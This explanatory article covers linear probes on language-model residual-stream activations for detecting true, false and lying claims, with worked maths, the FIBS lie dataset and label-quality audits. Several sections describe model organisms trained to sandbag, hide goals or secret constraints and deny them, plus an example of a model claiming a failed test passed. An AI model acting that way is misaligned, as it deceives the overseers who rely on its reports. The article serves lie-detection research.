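# Linear probes on residual-stream activations for detecting labelled claims in language models, compared with other internal signals

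## What a linear probe on the residual stream is

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes internally. For a language model, a program that continues text one piece at a time, the property is often whether a statement is true. Researchers run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand statements known to be true or false, record its internal numbers, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. If the classifier then sorts new statements correctly, the model's internal state must differ systematically between true and false statements.

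Language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so their wording gives a reader little help in telling the two apart. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the goal as a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement. Probes are a crude approach to that goal, but they take little compute and remain in regular use. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe both the "dumbest possible technique" for looking inside a model and a workhorse of the field. As an example, it cites Anthropic's use of a probe to estimate how often its model Mythos registered that it was in a test (between 8 and 17 percent of the time).

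### From text to the residual stream

Large language models are usually transformers, and probes use vectors from inside them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that also carries information about the token's position, and passes the embeddings through a stack of similar blocks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 blocks or more. Each block has two main parts. For every token, the attention part computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the tokens before it, with the largest weights on the most relevant tokens. The feedforward part then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one,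 appends it to the text and repeats the process.

For probing, the important detail is how the blocks hand on their results. A block does not replace the vector that comes into it. It computes an output and adds that output on. If h₀ is a token's embedding and oₖ is whatever block k adds, then after block ℓ the token's vector is

h_ℓ = h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Papers on probing usually count a whole block as one layer, so "layer 15" means the sum after the fifteenth block. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector from the middle of the stack holds the accumulated results of everything below it.

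Elhage and colleagues also observe that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that acts on the stream to match, does not change the model's behavior. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything by itself, so it makes more sense to classify with a weighted sum of all the coordinates than to look for one meaningful coordinate. If a matrix Q rotates the stream, a weighted sum with weights Qw gives the same score that w gave before the rotation.

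Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) works mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 320 activations. Like most earlier work on truth, the paper uses the final token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the entire sentence.

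### The probe's score

Given an activation h, a linear probe computes one number:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if the stream had three coordinates instead of thousands, with h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (2, 1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the score s would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this score into a probability of about 0.62.

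Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction. The bias shifts the point where the score crosses zero. When the labels are true and false, researchers call w a truth direction. They obtain it from labelled examples by logistic regression or, more simply, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other.

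Notation varies between papers more than the method does. *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 study of probes for sabotage and deception, divides w·h by a fixed scale before adding b. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation μ from h and drop the separate bias. Since w·(h − μ) = w·h − w·μ, the constant −w·μ acts as the bias. Both approaches keep the language model frozen and fit only the probe's weights.

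A linear probe's results are easier to interpret than a more flexible classifier's. A flexible classifier might compute the answer itself from other information in the activation, whereas a linear probe can only pick up a distinction that the model already represents linearly. A linear probe can still overfit, however. With 4,096 weights and a bias, it can in general fit any labelling of 354 statements, the size of one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, even if the labels are assigned by coin flip. Its score on the claims it was fitted to therefore shows very little, and it has to be tested on claims held out from the fitting.

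### What the labels describe

A labelled claim is a statement or a model's answer together with a label for some property. The simplest label is true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made many of their claims from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and the same sentence with another element's number, 34, is false. These are supplied claims, which people write and the model only processes. The model produces generated claims itself, and these are usually labelled by whether its answer was correct.

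Two other labels depend on more than facts about the world. The first is whether a given source supports the claim. Azaria and Mitchell contrast their own sentences with FEVER, a dataset that pairs each claim with a passage and labels whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. A true claim can lack support in its passage. The second label is whether the model is honest or lying, which depends on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty, eliciting a model's belief separately and checking that the belief stays consistent across related questions. It acknowledges that people still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Under this label, a model is wrong but not dishonest if it repeats an error it believes to be true.

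The choice of positive class is a convention. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels falsehoods as positive, while Marks and Tegmark label truths as positive, so a high score means opposite things in the two papers.

### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that a detector catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold slides from strict to lax. The area under it has a much simpler reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, writes the quantity in this form, which for a probe becomes

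AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Suppose three true claims score 3.1, 1.2 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.9, 0.4 and −2.0, making nine pairs of one true and one false claim. The first two true claims each score higher than all three false ones, which gives six points. The third scores lower than 0.9, ties with 0.4 and scores higher than −2.0, which gives one and a half. The AUROC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. It depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect it.

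An AUROC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. Two sets of scores can still differ when the AUROC is 0.5. Grendár simulates two bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and the AUROC settles at 0.5.

In medical testing, as *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* explains, an AUROC below 0.5 can mean that someone has told the software to treat high readings as a sign of illness when low readings are, and reversing the direction fixes the problem. With probes, the reversal can be a finding. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, which means the probe ranked them almost perfectly in the wrong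 order. Flipping its sign would correct the ranking of the negated sentences but reverse the ranking of the plain ones, so the probe had picked up something other than truth at those layers.

### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take measurements without disturbing it. At each layer they fitted softmax(Wh + b), which extends the score above to many classes. With two classes it reduces to that score, with w equal to the difference between the two rows of W. Their main result was that classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. In ResNet-50, an image network with residual connections, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last residual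 block.

Alain and Bengio argued that a probe measures how usable a layer's information is. A probe can therefore do better on a later layer, even though that layer cannot add information about the image that the layer below lacked. Similarly, a raw printout of an image file contains everything in a picture of a lion, but a person can recognise the lion more easily from the picture. They also found that a probe can improve without the network learning anything. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, passing the images through random layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

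Azaria and Mitchell applied the approach to true and false statements in 2023. Their classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, fitted to activations from OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics and always tested on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA2-7b. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, accuracy at the best layer was only 64 percent, with an AUROC of 0.76. The classifier tended to call plausible sentences true, and a stricter threshold, chosen on a separate portion of the sentences, raised accuracy to 71 percent. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the figures now matter mainly as the starting point of this line of work.

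Linear versions followed within months. They rest on the idea, older than transformers, that some properties correspond to directions in a network's activation space. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equalled the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman", as if changing gender meant adding a fixed vector. This idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

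The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Some transformers represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance. The weak form holds that some features are directions. There is plenty of evidence for particular cases, but Lee and colleagues argue that evidence for one feature doesn't show that another is a direction. Each result is specific to the model, layer, feature definition and dataset tested. Their best example is a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99 percent, so the information was represented linearly under a different definition of the feature.

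It is less obvious why models would encode truth linearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that separates the two kinds predicts later tokens in such text better. The toy model first memorized individual facts and then, over much longer training, learned to separate true from false linearly. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models, but the toy model shows only that this mechanism is possible.

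### What a high AUROC leaves open

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out claims, the activations at that layer and token contain linearly readable information that correlates with the label. The score doesn't show what that information is. In Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and countries, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence, so a probe trained only on those sentences might be tracking how probable the text is. The correlation is −0.63 for the negated versions, which is one reason to include them. Wording can also reveal the label, so a careful study compares the probe with a classifier given only the words.

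Fitting a probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe picks up, because the fitting procedure doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the correct answer in none of the 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, but removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11.

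Experiments that test whether the model uses a property therefore intervene on the activations, for example by steering, which adds a direction while the model runs. But w may be the wrong direction to add. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a probe's weights and a displacement between activations are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. If one coordinate is rescaled so that its values double, a displacement doubles in that coordinate while the matching probe weight halves. The direction used to read a property therefore need not be the direction that changes it.

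## How claims get their labels

Errors in the labels carry over to the probe, as do the assumptions behind them, such as that the model knows the facts in question. Factual labels come from four main sources. Labelling a claim as a lie also requires evidence of what the model believes.

### Sources of factual labels

The easiest method is to fill a sentence template from a knowledge base. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, took city and country names from GeoNames, a geographical database. A matching pair gives a true claim ("The city of Mâcon is located in France"), a mismatched pair gives a false one ("The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador"), and adding "not" reverses either label. The accuracy of these labels depends on the database and the rule for mismatching. For a second set of claims, the researchers took each drug's uses from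 the first sentence of its entry in DrugBank, a database of medicines. They made false claims by pairing the drug with a condition that shared no words with those uses. A real use mentioned only later in the entry could therefore end up in a claim labelled false.

Templates also make it easy to test a probe on facts it was trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, each with one true and one false ending ("The capital of France is" followed by Paris or Berlin). These make only 156 items, but the set has 400, so facts presumably recur, and Aiersilan split the items into training and test sets by label, not by fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each pair of names and its negated version on the same side of the split.

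FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, labels claims using evidence from Wikipedia, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" counts as supported if Wikipedia backs it up. Aiersilan dropped the unsettled claims to get two clean classes. He also gave the model the claims without the evidence, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and "supported" and "refuted" in effect became "true" and "false".

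Other sets pair a right answer with a wrong one. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular mistakes, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Aiersilan took the correct choice for each question and drew one of the incorrect choices at random. HaluEval-QA adds a passage to each question. If the passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the right answer is 1932 and the hallucinated answer might be 1936. GPT-style models wrote the hallucinated answers, so these may also differ from the right ones in style. The model under test can check the answer against the passage, so the label is closer to "supported by this source" than to "true".

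In the fourth method, the model writes its own answer and a second model grades it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenHalDet* across 17 datasets, from trivia to code and tool use. Their grader, GPT-4o-mini, receives the task, any context, the reference answers, any known wrong answers and the response, and labels the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. If the reference answer to a question about the author of *Middlemarch* is "George Eliot", a grader can accept "Mary Ann Evans, who wrote as George Eliot", which an exact text match would reject. Each response gets a single label, even if it is a long answer with one wrong detail, because smaller units such as sentences or claims are hard to define consistently across such different tasks. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions, so their scores cover only the questions that the model tried to answer.

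### Supplied and generated claims

The first three methods produce supplied claims, and the fourth produces generated ones. Aiersilan calls his method for supplied claims the paired-label protocol. He joins the question to an answer from the benchmark, runs the model once over the combined text, and takes the activation at the answer's last token.

An AUROC of 0.9 means something different on a paired set than on generated answers. In a paired set, every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a detector that used only the question would give both versions the same score, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. In a set of generated answers, each question appears with one answer, and models tend to get the easy questions right, so a detector can score above 0.5 from the difficulty of the question alone. If a model answered every easy question correctly and every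 hard one incorrectly, a detector that recognised hard questions and ignored the answers would reach an AUROC of 1.

Supplied and generated wrong answers also differ in how likely the model is to produce them. A supplied wrong answer may be one the model would never have given, so a probe can do well by detecting that the answer is improbable. This clue is much weaker for generated answers, which the model found likely enough to write. That may be part of why Azaria and Mitchell's classifier lost accuracy when it moved from their own sentences to those that OPT-6.7b had generated. A high score on supplied answers shows that the activations separate right answers from wrong ones written by someone else. To find out whether a probe detects the model's own mistakes, a user needs its score on generated answers and some check that it is not just detecting hard questions. The choice also affects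 comparisons with methods that sample new answers to the question because, as Aiersilan points out, those methods do not use the supplied answer.

### A third label: neither true nor false

All these labels describe the world, or a reference text, whereas a probe is supposed to recover something about the model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for treating it as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define three labels relative to K, the probabilistic knowledge that a model acquired in training. For a claim φ and two thresholds ζ and ξ, φ is

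- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

These probabilities can't be read directly from a model, so the researchers used stand-ins. They kept the database labels for true and false claims. For the third class they invented names, reasoning that no model can have learned anything about a place that doesn't exist. They randomly recombined letter sequences from real names, then checked the results against databases and Google Search. Of 500 invented city names, 219 passed these checks. One resulting claim is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". With similar sets for medicines and word definitions, they had about 22,650 claims, which they ran through 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

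They then tested three binary probes, fitted at the last token to true and false claims only. They added conformal prediction to let the probes decline to answer. This method uses held-out claims to find the range of scores typical of each label. The ranges are wide enough that, on average, a claim's score falls in the range for its correct label at least 90 percent of the time. A claim whose score fell in both ranges, or in neither, counted as "neither". If the probes had found a direction specific to truth, the scores of invented claims should have fallen outside both ranges. In Llama-3-8B, most of the invented-city claims scored inside one of them, and similar confident errors occurred across the models.

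The study scores probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The simplest binary probe, based on the difference between the class averages, scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on claims about cities, depending on the model. It scored 0.36 to 0.42 on claims about word definitions, 41 percent of which use invented words.

The researchers' own probe, sAwMIL, has three classes and uses the activations of every token. To train the part that recognises true claims, they treat each claim as a bag of token activations. They train a first classifier on the assumption that a true claim contains at least one token carrying the signal and that other claims contain none. They score all the tokens in the true claims with this classifier, and keep as positives only the highest-scoring tokens that also belong to the part of the sentence that determines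 whether the claim is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They then train a final linear classifier to separate these tokens from all the rest. They repeat the procedure for "false" and "neither", and combine the three scores into probabilities.

sAwMIL did far better than the binary probes, but the reason is less clear than the headline scores suggest. Those scores leave out every claim on which the probe abstained. The table below gives transfer results, averaged over the 16 models, where each probe trained on one dataset and faced the other two.

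| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, difference of averages, last token | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-class linear classifier, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all claims counted | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

When all claims are counted, sAwMIL is only slightly ahead of an ordinary three-class classifier that uses the last token. When tested on the kind of claim it was trained on, the ordinary classifier is marginally better on two of the datasets (about 0.82 against 0.79 on medicines, and 0.89 against 0.87 on word definitions). Most of the gain over the binary probes therefore seems to come from training on a third class. Using every token helps when the end of the claim isn't marked. If the ordinary classifier has to score every token and take the highest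 score, its transfer results drop to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's stay about the same.

The comparison is uneven, because the binary probes were trained without invented names and the three-class probes were trained on many. The three-class probes may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which isn't quite the same as detecting that the model lacks knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented claims are substitutes that need further validation. The same doubt affects their finding that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, because both directions also have to exclude the invented claims, and that alone can make them less opposed. The design also doesn't fully solve the Bissau problem. Half of the 1,400 real cities were drawn at random from the less populous ones, and a small model may have no knowledge of some of them, but claims about them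 are still labelled true or false.

### What a label for lying must establish

Because lying depends on belief, *Telling FIBS* targets only knowing falsehoods, where the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. The definition does not consider intent, and it excludes misleading truths. A knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken and states the opposite of what it believes.

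The paper accepts any one of three tests as establishing that a model believes a statement:

1. Contextual evidence. The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then tells the user that it passed.
2. Neutral elicitation. Something in the prompt pushes the model toward the falsehood, and when researchers remove it with the smallest possible change, the model states the truth with high probability. The MASK benchmark's separate questions about belief work in a similar spirit.
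3. Training. The model performs well on training text that it could not predict well without having learned the statement. This covers both common knowledge and beliefs that researchers have deliberately trained in.

If the first test settles the matter, the falsehood is contextual, and anyone can assign the label by reading the transcript. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective. Suppose two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. Their transcripts can be identical word for word, but only the model with the goal is lying. Falsehoods about well-known facts are technically introspective, but almost any competent model knows the facts, so the paper treats these falsehoods as nearly contextual.

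Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect in bulk, because the same label applies for every model. The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, about three quarters of which add a follow-up question to examples from existing datasets. A typical one starts with a truthful or deceptive answer from MASK, adds "Did you answer accurately?", and ends with "Yes" or "No". The label applies to that last reply, so a model that lied and then admits it counts as honest. The dataset combines both kinds of answer with both replies, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising that the first answer was a lie. Nearly all of these claims are supplied to the probed model, although other models wrote some of them. Of the probed models, only Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron-3 Super wrote any of the transcripts, 3 and 0.7 percent respectively.

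The researchers estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 0.57 to 0.99 percent. They measured this as the rate of disagreement with another model, Claude Fable 5, so it misses any error that Fable shares with the original labels. Noise at this level has little effect on AUROC. If a fraction *a* of the labelled positives and a fraction *b* of the labelled negatives are really in the other class, a flawless detector gets an expected AUROC of 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, which is about 0.993 for FIBS.

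The labels in other datasets look much less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) audited Harm Pressure, a set of supposed lies in which a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly under a benign framing and incorrectly under a harmful one. The questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the audit suggested that roughly a third of them may be mislabelled. Among the Llama 3.3 70B samples, the auditing model disagreed with 34 percent of the labels on lies and 13 percent of those on honest answers. If every disagreement meant a flipped label, a perfect detector would score only about 0.77. The true effect may be smaller, since a model can still answer against its own belief when the official answer is wrong, and Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the errors matter.

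### Model organisms and the problem of verifying belief

To produce introspective falsehoods, researchers often train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour, such as underperforming on tests, and usually trained to deny it. Because the researchers installed the behaviour, they seem to know when the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this inference often fails. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to produce those words in response to that question without representing the claim as false.

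They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of the required beliefs in most of them.

| Family | Hidden behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Performs badly unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitates a weaker model unless given a password | None beyond the behaviour |
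| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 behaviours and resists confessing | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word never appears in training, yet the hints identify it |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction while denying that it can decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in training |
| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a trigger phrase | The phrases used in testing never appear in training |
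| Gender Secret | Assumes a fixed gender for the user and denies knowing it | The assumption shows up in new prompts where gender matters only indirectly |

The middle three rule out simple memorisation, but a model could still have learned a general pattern linking prompts to responses. Gender Secret has the strongest evidence, but that evidence weakened in further testing. On new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender, the original model trained to treat users as female assumed a male user 23 percent of the time.

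Asking the models doesn't settle the question either, because many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes confesses to things it was never trained to do. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours, the ordinary version of Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. A false denial from a model this unreliable about itself may be a mistake rather than a lie.

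These objections apply to two of the three FIBS tests. The training test depends on the claim that a model could not have done well in training without learning the belief, but a reflex may work just as well. Neutral elicitation shows what the model says once the pressure is gone, but Cooney and colleagues require the model to know it is lying in the context where it lies. A role-play prompt, for instance, may lead the model to adopt the false belief temporarily.

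The researchers' own solution was to train 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. They discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief, then tested whether it carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The version of Gender Secret built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78 percent of these cases, and the maths-sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of held-out questions.

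This approach has a problem that Cooney and colleagues call circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so the evaluation can include only lies that researchers already have some way of detecting. Their filter favours any detector that reads the written reasoning. Other detectors, including probes, did much worse on these organisms than on lies the models were prompted to tell. Researchers could in principle replace the written reasoning with evidence from inside the model, but labels based on activations would be a poor independent check on a detector that also uses activations.

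## Choosing the layer and token, and fitting the probe

Fitting a linear probe to labelled claims takes little computing. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, ran about 45,000 statements through LLaMA3-8B and collected the activations in under two hours on a single graphics card. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which activations to use, and in making sure that this decision doesn't flatter the final score. The usual procedure has seven steps:

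1. Divide the labelled claims into a training set, a validation set and a test set, keeping related claims together.
2. Run the frozen model once on each claim and store the residual-stream vectors at every candidate layer.
3. Reduce each claim to one vector per layer, either by taking a single token, usually the last, or by averaging over tokens.
4. Centre the vectors. Compute the mean μ of the training vectors and subtract it from every vector, including those in the validation and test sets.
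5. Fit the weights w on the training claims, separately at each layer.
6. Compare the layers and any other settings on the validation claims, and pick one combination.
7. Score the test claims once with that probe and compute the AUROC.

The related claims in step 1 include the true and false versions of one fact, and several questions about one document. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) probed models' answers to questions about company filings. One of its question sets drew 1,138 questions from 278 documents. Splitting the questions at random put questions about the same document in both the training and test sets, and raised the AUROC by up to 0.03.

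To collect activations for generated answers, researchers often rerun the model on the prompt and finished answer together. Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the second run reproduces the activations from generation.

Centring matters most for probes without a bias term, such as those of Poulis and colleagues, because it takes the place of one. Many researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training set. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), this keeps a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the probe.

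### Which token to read

The final token is the usual choice because it is the only position whose activation can depend on the whole claim, but the model may not store anything about the claim's truth there. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Their prompt contained two labelled examples followed by an unlabelled false claim: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They saved the activations from a second version with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the claim true. Then they repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one and measuring how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

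In LLaMA-2-13B, the replacement had a large effect in three places. This is unsurprising at the city name, where the prompts differ, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The third place was the last word of the claim and the full stop after it. The two prompts have identical words there, so any difference must come from what the model computed from earlier tokens. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these activations store whether the claim is true. In LLaMA-2-70B, the pattern appeared for claims about cities but not for Spanish translations.

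They read the full stop rather than the last word because, at the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. Claims ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Using a token that is the same in every claim avoids this. In chat models, the end-of-turn token, which closes the model's reply, serves the same purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used it for its own probe.

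The final token is a worse place to probe when a model keeps writing after it has answered. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that information about correctness peaks at the tokens of the exact answer and is weaker at the end of the text. If a model replies "The capital is Canberra, which surprises many visitors", the best token to probe would be the last one in "Canberra". But someone first has to find the answer within the reply. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the same objection to any fixed position, so their sAwMIL probe searches for the relevant tokens. The choice doesn't always matter. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tried the final token, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer, and found consistent trends across all three.

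The alternative to a single token is to combine all of them. If the probe gives token t the score s_t = w·h_t + b, the common ways to combine the scores of T tokens are

- the mean, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T
- the maximum, the highest s_t
- the maximum of rolling means, the highest average over any run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens.

Because the score is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. The mean works well if the property runs through the whole answer, but in a long text it can hide a property that appears in only a few tokens. Suppose 990 tokens score −0.5 and ten tokens containing a false claim score 3 on a probe for falsehood. The mean is −0.465, close to the −0.5 of a text with no false claim, whereas the maximum is 3. For this reason, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which deals with harmful content in long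 inputs, recommends taking the highest-scoring token. However, a single outlier token can determine the maximum. The rolling mean is a compromise between the two.

No single way of selecting or combining tokens did best in every experiment. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the last token, on the mean over tokens and on every token separately, and chose the mean because it transferred best between kinds of truth. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of corporate reporting topics, the last token did best on the easiest of three tasks and the maximum did best on the two harder ones. For detecting hallucinations, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although it took the maximum of learned features inside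 a small network, not of linear scores.

A probe can perform poorly when it scores a different kind of vector from the one it was fitted to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions estimated at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the maximum. This did worse than reading only the last token in every reported comparison. The mean and spread of activations differ from token to token, so a direction that separates the classes at the last token may not separate them elsewhere. The study did not try taking the maximum with a direction fitted to all tokens, so its result doesn't count against that method.

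### Three ways to fit the direction

The commonest method is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Let yᵢ be +1 if claim i is true and −1 if it is false. The method chooses w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the average loss over the n training claims. It is small when true claims have large positive scores and false ones have large negative scores. The second term penalizes long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that the log odds of a claim being true are a linear function of its activation, but makes no further assumption about how the activations are distributed.

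The second method needs no optimisation:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the true and false claims. Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe. It is the ideal classifier only under the strong assumption that the activations in each class scatter equally in every direction around their average.

The third method corrects for unequal scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

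Σ is the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. Subtracting μ₊ from each true claim's activation and μ₋ from each false claim's before computing Σ keeps the gap between the classes from counting as scatter. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. This method is called linear discriminant analysis, and Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1936.

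The correction assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If both also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and are equally common, the method gives the exact log odds. The logarithm of each class's density contains the same quadratic term in h, so the quadratic terms cancel in the subtraction and leave

log odds = w·h − w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2

Logistic regression fits log odds of this form. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under these conditions and with unlimited data, it finds the same direction. With limited data the two directions can differ. They use the corrected difference of means only when the test claims come from the same dataset as the training claims, and the plain one otherwise, because a correction fitted to the scatter in one dataset may not suit another.

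### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates and the training set had three true and three false claims. The activations average (4, 1) for the true claims and (2, −1) for the false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 2). The table gives each claim's score, without the bias, under this direction and under the corrected one.

| Claim | Activation | Score with (2, 2) | Score with (1.25, 17) |
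|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 1) | 2 | 17 |
| True | (4, 1.5) | 11 | 30.5 |
| True | (8, 0.5) | 17 | 18.5 |
| False | (−2, −1) | −6 | −19.5 |
| False | (2, −0.5) | 3 | −6 |
| False | (6, −1.5) | 9 | −18 |

The difference of means ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. The first true claim, with a score of 2, ranks below two false claims with scores of 3 and 9.

The corrected direction takes the scatter into account. After subtracting each class's average, the horizontal coordinate has a variance of 32/3, the vertical coordinate has a variance of 1/6, and their covariance is −2/3. Inverting the matrix gives

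Σ⁻¹ = [0.125, 0.5; 0.5, 8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying by (2, 2) gives (1.25, 17). This direction ranks all nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

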